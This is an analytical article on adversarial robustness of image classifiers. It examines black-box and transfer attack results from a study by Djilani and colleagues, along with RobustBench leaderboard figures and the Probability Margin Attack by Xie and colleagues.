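| Swin-L | 25.98 | 8.65 | 1.65 | 1.26 |

The first three networks had standard adversarial training. The other four came from Liu and colleagues, who added extensive pretraining, heavy data augmentation, regularisation and weight averaging. Two further targets were a small vision transformer and an ensemble of one robust and one ordinary network.

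### Few successes, or few adversarial examples?

Djilani and colleagues conclude that even advanced black-box attacks struggle against simple adversarial training. In their tests, LGV, one of the strongest transfer attacks, fooled an ordinary ResNet50 on 90.11% of images but the adversarially trained one on less than 3%.

A low success rate can mean that the attack is weak or that few images have an adversarial example within the limit. AutoAttack succeeded on 43.84% of images for the hardened ResNet50, so at least that many have such an example. Square Attack succeeded about 37% as often as AutoAttack, and the best attack in the last column only 8% as often. The claim is therefore much more accurate for attacks that depend on ordinary surrogates than for a search that queries the target directly.

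The low query budget probably limited Square Attack, but less than one might expect, because Djilani and colleagues rescaled the attack's schedule to fit 1,000 queries. With that schedule, its squares shrink to about 13 pixels wide on a 224-by-224 image. In AutoAttack, which uses 5,000 queries and no rescaling, they shrink only to 25 pixels. More queries would probably not have closed the gap, because Square Attack was 19.1 points behind on the ImageNet network that Croce and Hein attacked with AutoAttack's larger budget.

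A limit of 1,000 queries is severe for SignFlip. RayS, another hard-label attack, kept improving for about 10,000 iterations on CIFAR-10, where the images are much smaller. SignFlip's 4.29% on ResNet50 is therefore weak evidence of what a hard-label search over signs could achieve on that model.

Djilani and colleagues checked whether larger budgets would change their conclusion, but at ε = 4/255 they report this check only for BASES and TREMBA, not for Square Attack or SignFlip. With four times the computation, TREMBA's success rate on the hardened ResNet50 rose from 3.56% to 5.24%, while BASES stayed below 3%. In a later test at ε = 16/255, they call the effect of extra queries negligible, although doubling TREMBA's queries raised its success rate from 32.67% to 37.79%.

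### What a robust surrogate adds

An attacker can also choose a better surrogate. Djilani and colleagues repeated the attacks with an adversarially trained WideResNet-101-2 as the surrogate and added a robust Swin-B for BASES. The transfer column shows the best attack that used only the WideResNet.

| Target | Square Attack | BASES, ordinary surrogates | BASES, robust surrogates | Best transfer attack, robust surrogate |
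|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 20.58% | 2.36% | 11.95% | 14.40% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 8.56% | 1.16% | 12.02% | 9.74% |
| Swin-L | 8.65% | 1.26% | 12.55% | 8.95% |

On the two stronger networks, gradients from a different robust network worked slightly better than 1,000 queries to the target. MI-FGSM, which takes ten gradient steps with momentum, fooled Swin-L on 8.94% of images without querying it. BASES did better still, but it had an unusual advantage because its extra surrogate came from the same developers as both targets and was trained with the same recipe.

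This is probably because robust networks have similar gradients. Djilani and colleagues compared gradients on 1,000 images and found that those of robust targets agreed more closely with those of robust surrogates than with those of ordinary ones, even when the architectures were very different. But the surrogate has to match the target in robustness. Against an ordinary ResNet50, robust surrogates lowered success rates by 35 points on average.

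LGV gained little from the robust surrogate because it first trains the surrogate further at a high learning rate, which removed its robustness. When Djilani and colleagues used AutoAttack to test ten networks produced this way, the networks' robust accuracy had fallen to zero. Another attack, GHOST, perturbs the surrogate's connections without retraining it, and the ten variants it produced kept an average robust accuracy of 51.54%.

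These results show that Square Attack was far ahead in the first table mainly because its rivals used poorly matched surrogates. Its lead there is therefore weaker evidence for searching over signs than it first appeared. With a suitable surrogate, a continuous attack can match Square Attack on the strongest networks, although Square Attack remained ahead on ResNet18.

### Does white-box robustness carry over?

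Djilani and colleagues also argue that networks built to withstand AutoAttack resist black-box attacks. Their Square Attack results support this better than those of any other attack they ran. Square Attack ranks the seven networks in the first table in the same order as AutoAttack, and its success rate on each is between 32% and 41% of AutoAttack's. The order among the last four is uncertain, since their Square Attack results differ by only 0.34 points and vary by about 0.1 between runs.

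The steady ratio suggests that the newest networks have fewer adversarial examples within the limit, so both attacks find fewer. The paper instead attributes Square Attack's weaker results on these networks to differences between their decision boundaries and the surrogate's. That explanation cannot be right, because Square Attack doesn't use a surrogate.

The ensemble is an exception to the general claim. AutoAttack succeeded on 25.48% of images against it, slightly less than against any of the other eight networks, but BASES succeeded on 4.77%, more than against any of the others. Djilani and colleagues suspect that the ensemble's ordinary half is vulnerable to attacks computed on ordinary surrogates. A good result against AutoAttack therefore does not guarantee a good ranking against every transfer attack, although the success rates here were low in absolute terms.

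The results cannot show whether a search over signs exposes gradient masking in these networks. AutoAttack already runs Square Attack with five times as many queries, so a shorter run of the same search would be very unlikely to beat AutoAttack. Testing for masking requires results from gradient attacks alone.

### Why SignHunter did so much more damage

SignHunter raised the error of an older hardened ImageNet network to 90.75% with 1,000 queries, the same number Square Attack had here. Its success rate was about 87%, compared with 16.05% for Square Attack on ResNet50. The attacks differ, but a gap this large is more likely due to the training method and ε.

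The older network's ensemble adversarial training relied partly on perturbations computed for other networks. Such perturbations rarely reveal weaknesses that an attack can exploit by querying the target and adapting to it. PGD training, by contrast, has already searched for these weaknesses in the network being trained.

SignHunter also had a perturbation limit of 0.0625 of the brightness range, four times the limit in *RobustBlack*. A larger limit can make an attack much more successful. TREMBA's success rate on the hardened ResNet50 rose from 3.56% at ε = 4/255 to 9.52% at 8/255 and 32.67% at 16/255. Training still made a difference at 16/255, where TREMBA succeeded on only 16.41% of images for Swin-L.

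Square Attack's success rate at ε = 16/255 would allow a much closer comparison, but Djilani and colleagues report it inconsistently. In one passage, they give a rate of 79% with the larger ε and twice as many queries, as an example of the gap between the ordinary and hardened networks narrowing. In another, adversarial training reduces the rate from 79.04% to 16.06%, which suggests that the 79% figure is for the ordinary ResNet50.

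If the 79% was measured on the hardened network, the larger ε could explain most of SignHunter's success, since a similar search would have done almost as much damage to a PGD-trained network. If it was measured on the ordinary network, the training method could explain much more. Running SignHunter on the hardened ResNet50 with ε at 0.0625 and 1,000 queries would settle the question.

### The leaderboards

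As of 2 April 2026, the leading network on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard was a WideResNet-94-16 from 2024, with 73.71% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255 and 93.68% accuracy without an attack. Its developers used 300 million synthetic images to train it. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 robust networks on this leaderboard, all published between 2018 and 2024.

For ImageNet, Djilani and colleagues list Liu and colleagues' Swin-L first, with 59.56% accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 4/255, followed by an ensemble of ConvNeXtV2 and Swin-L with 58.50% and ConvNeXt-L with 58.48%. The strongest networks are also closely related. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) considered the 24 highest-ranked ImageNet networks as of February 2025 but excluded seven as too closely related to Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L, which were already in the study. The seven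 were those two networks, their smaller versions, and three networks built on one of the two. Results from several top entries may therefore provide little more evidence than results from one training recipe.

In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) have since claimed a higher CIFAR-10 figure of 76.63% without adversarial training. Their network is randomised, and its internal units behave like coupled oscillators. They measured the figure with the version of AutoAttack for randomised models and say it is not directly comparable with leaderboard figures. There is reason for caution, because adaptive attacks reduced the accuracy of another defence, Ensemble everything everywhere, far below what AutoAttack had found.

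*RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, invites outside researchers to submit adaptive evaluations so that developers do not simply tune their defences to AutoAttack. On the April 2026 CIFAR-10 leaderboard, 16 networks have a best-known robust accuracy below their accuracy under AutoAttack. The next table groups these networks by the attack that produced the lower figure.

| Attack behind the lower figure | Networks | Drop, in points |
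|---|---|---|
| MultiTargeted, a gradient attack, together with AutoAttack | 11 | 0.01 to 0.13 |
| Adapted AutoAttack | 1 | 0.37 |
| Auto-PGD with BPDA | 2 | 2.18 and 3.14 |
| AutoAttack plus Auto-PGD transferred from the network the defence was built on | 1 | 7.08 |
| Auto-PGD, and Square Attack with 30 restarts | 1 | 11.10 |

The last row is the k-winners-take-all network, whose accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. Only in this row does the leaderboard list a search over signs, Square Attack, as a reason for the lower figure, and both the network and the attack predate 2021. No figure on that leaderboard comes from a sign-pattern search introduced in 2025 or 2026. On CIFAR-100, MALT (2024), the most recent attack listed for the top entry, lowered that entry's accuracy by only 0.01 points, or one image in 10,000.

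### A gradient attack on probabilities

Leaderboard figures can still be slightly too high for networks with usable gradients. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, tested this with the Probability Margin Attack (PMA). Its loss is the highest probability among the wrong classes minus the true class's probability:

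L = p_max − p_y.

Margin loss uses the raw scores instead, and that difference equals log p_max − log p_y. Its gradient therefore gives equal weight to raising log p_max and lowering log p_y. The gradient of the new loss is

∇L = p_max · ∇log p_max − p_y · ∇log p_y,

so each part counts in proportion to the current probability of its class.

This can change the sign of an attack's step. Suppose the true class has a probability of 0.6 and the most likely wrong class 0.3, and brightening a pixel raises their logarithms at rates of 0.3 and 0.4. The slope of the margin loss is 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, so an attack using that loss brightens the pixel. The slope of the new loss is 0.3 × 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.3 = −0.06, so PMA darkens it.

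PMA runs in two stages. In the main experiments, the first 25 of 100 steps use only one part of the loss, either raising p_max or lowering p_y, and the remaining steps use both. Xie and colleagues took this scheme from an earlier attack designed for imbalanced gradients. Within each stage, the step size starts at 2ε and shrinks smoothly towards zero. Early steps in each stage therefore jump between corners of the box, as PGD with steps of 2ε did on the defences that RayS exposed, while later steps can settle anywhere inside it.

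Xie and colleagues attacked 29 leading networks from RobustBench. On ImageNet, PGD with the new loss lowered accuracy by over a percentage point more than with the best of cross-entropy, margin loss and DLR on 10 of 11 networks. These tests would not reveal a weakness of the new loss. If a defence inflates the scores until p_y is almost 1, both parts of the loss's gradient nearly vanish, as the gradient of cross-entropy does. DLR is designed to avoid that problem.

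PMA alone came close to AutoAttack in about 3% of the running time. It left lower accuracy than AutoAttack on two of ten CIFAR-10 networks and tied on a third. On the 11 ImageNet networks, it was between 0.08 and 0.34 points behind. Adding targeted Auto-PGD gave a combination called PMA+, which beat AutoAttack on all 29 networks in a quarter of the time:

| Images | Networks | Further drop below AutoAttack's figure, in points |
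|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.02 to 0.15 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 0.02 to 0.09 |
| ImageNet | 11 | 0.03 to 0.09 |

PMA+ consists of two gradient attacks, and on these networks it found slightly more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, which also includes Square Attack's search over signs. A few images might still be vulnerable only to Square Attack, but the totals show no sign of widespread gradient masking that such a search would expose.

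Xie and colleagues then attacked the ten CIFAR-10 networks with a combination of 17 gradient attacks. For nine of them, the measured robust accuracy was 0.07 to 0.18 percentage points lower than with AutoAttack. For the tenth, an ensemble of a robust and an ordinary network, it was 0.99 points lower, at 67.07% instead of 68.06%, which would have moved the ensemble down two places among the ten. RobustBench still listed it at 68.06% in April 2026.

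The choice of test images can matter more than these improvements in the attack. Under AutoAttack, Xie and colleagues measured 57.26% accuracy for Swin-L, 2.3 points below the leaderboard figure in *RobustBlack*. They measured 58.31% for an ensemble that appears to be the one ranked second on that leaderboard, behind Swin-L. If these are the same networks, their order most likely reversed because the two evaluations used different sets of images.

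They also assembled CC1M, a set of a million varied images filtered from a larger collection of captioned images. Since the images have no ImageNet labels, they compared each network's prediction under attack with its prediction on the clean image. They report a significant gap between robustness on CC1M and on the ImageNet test set.
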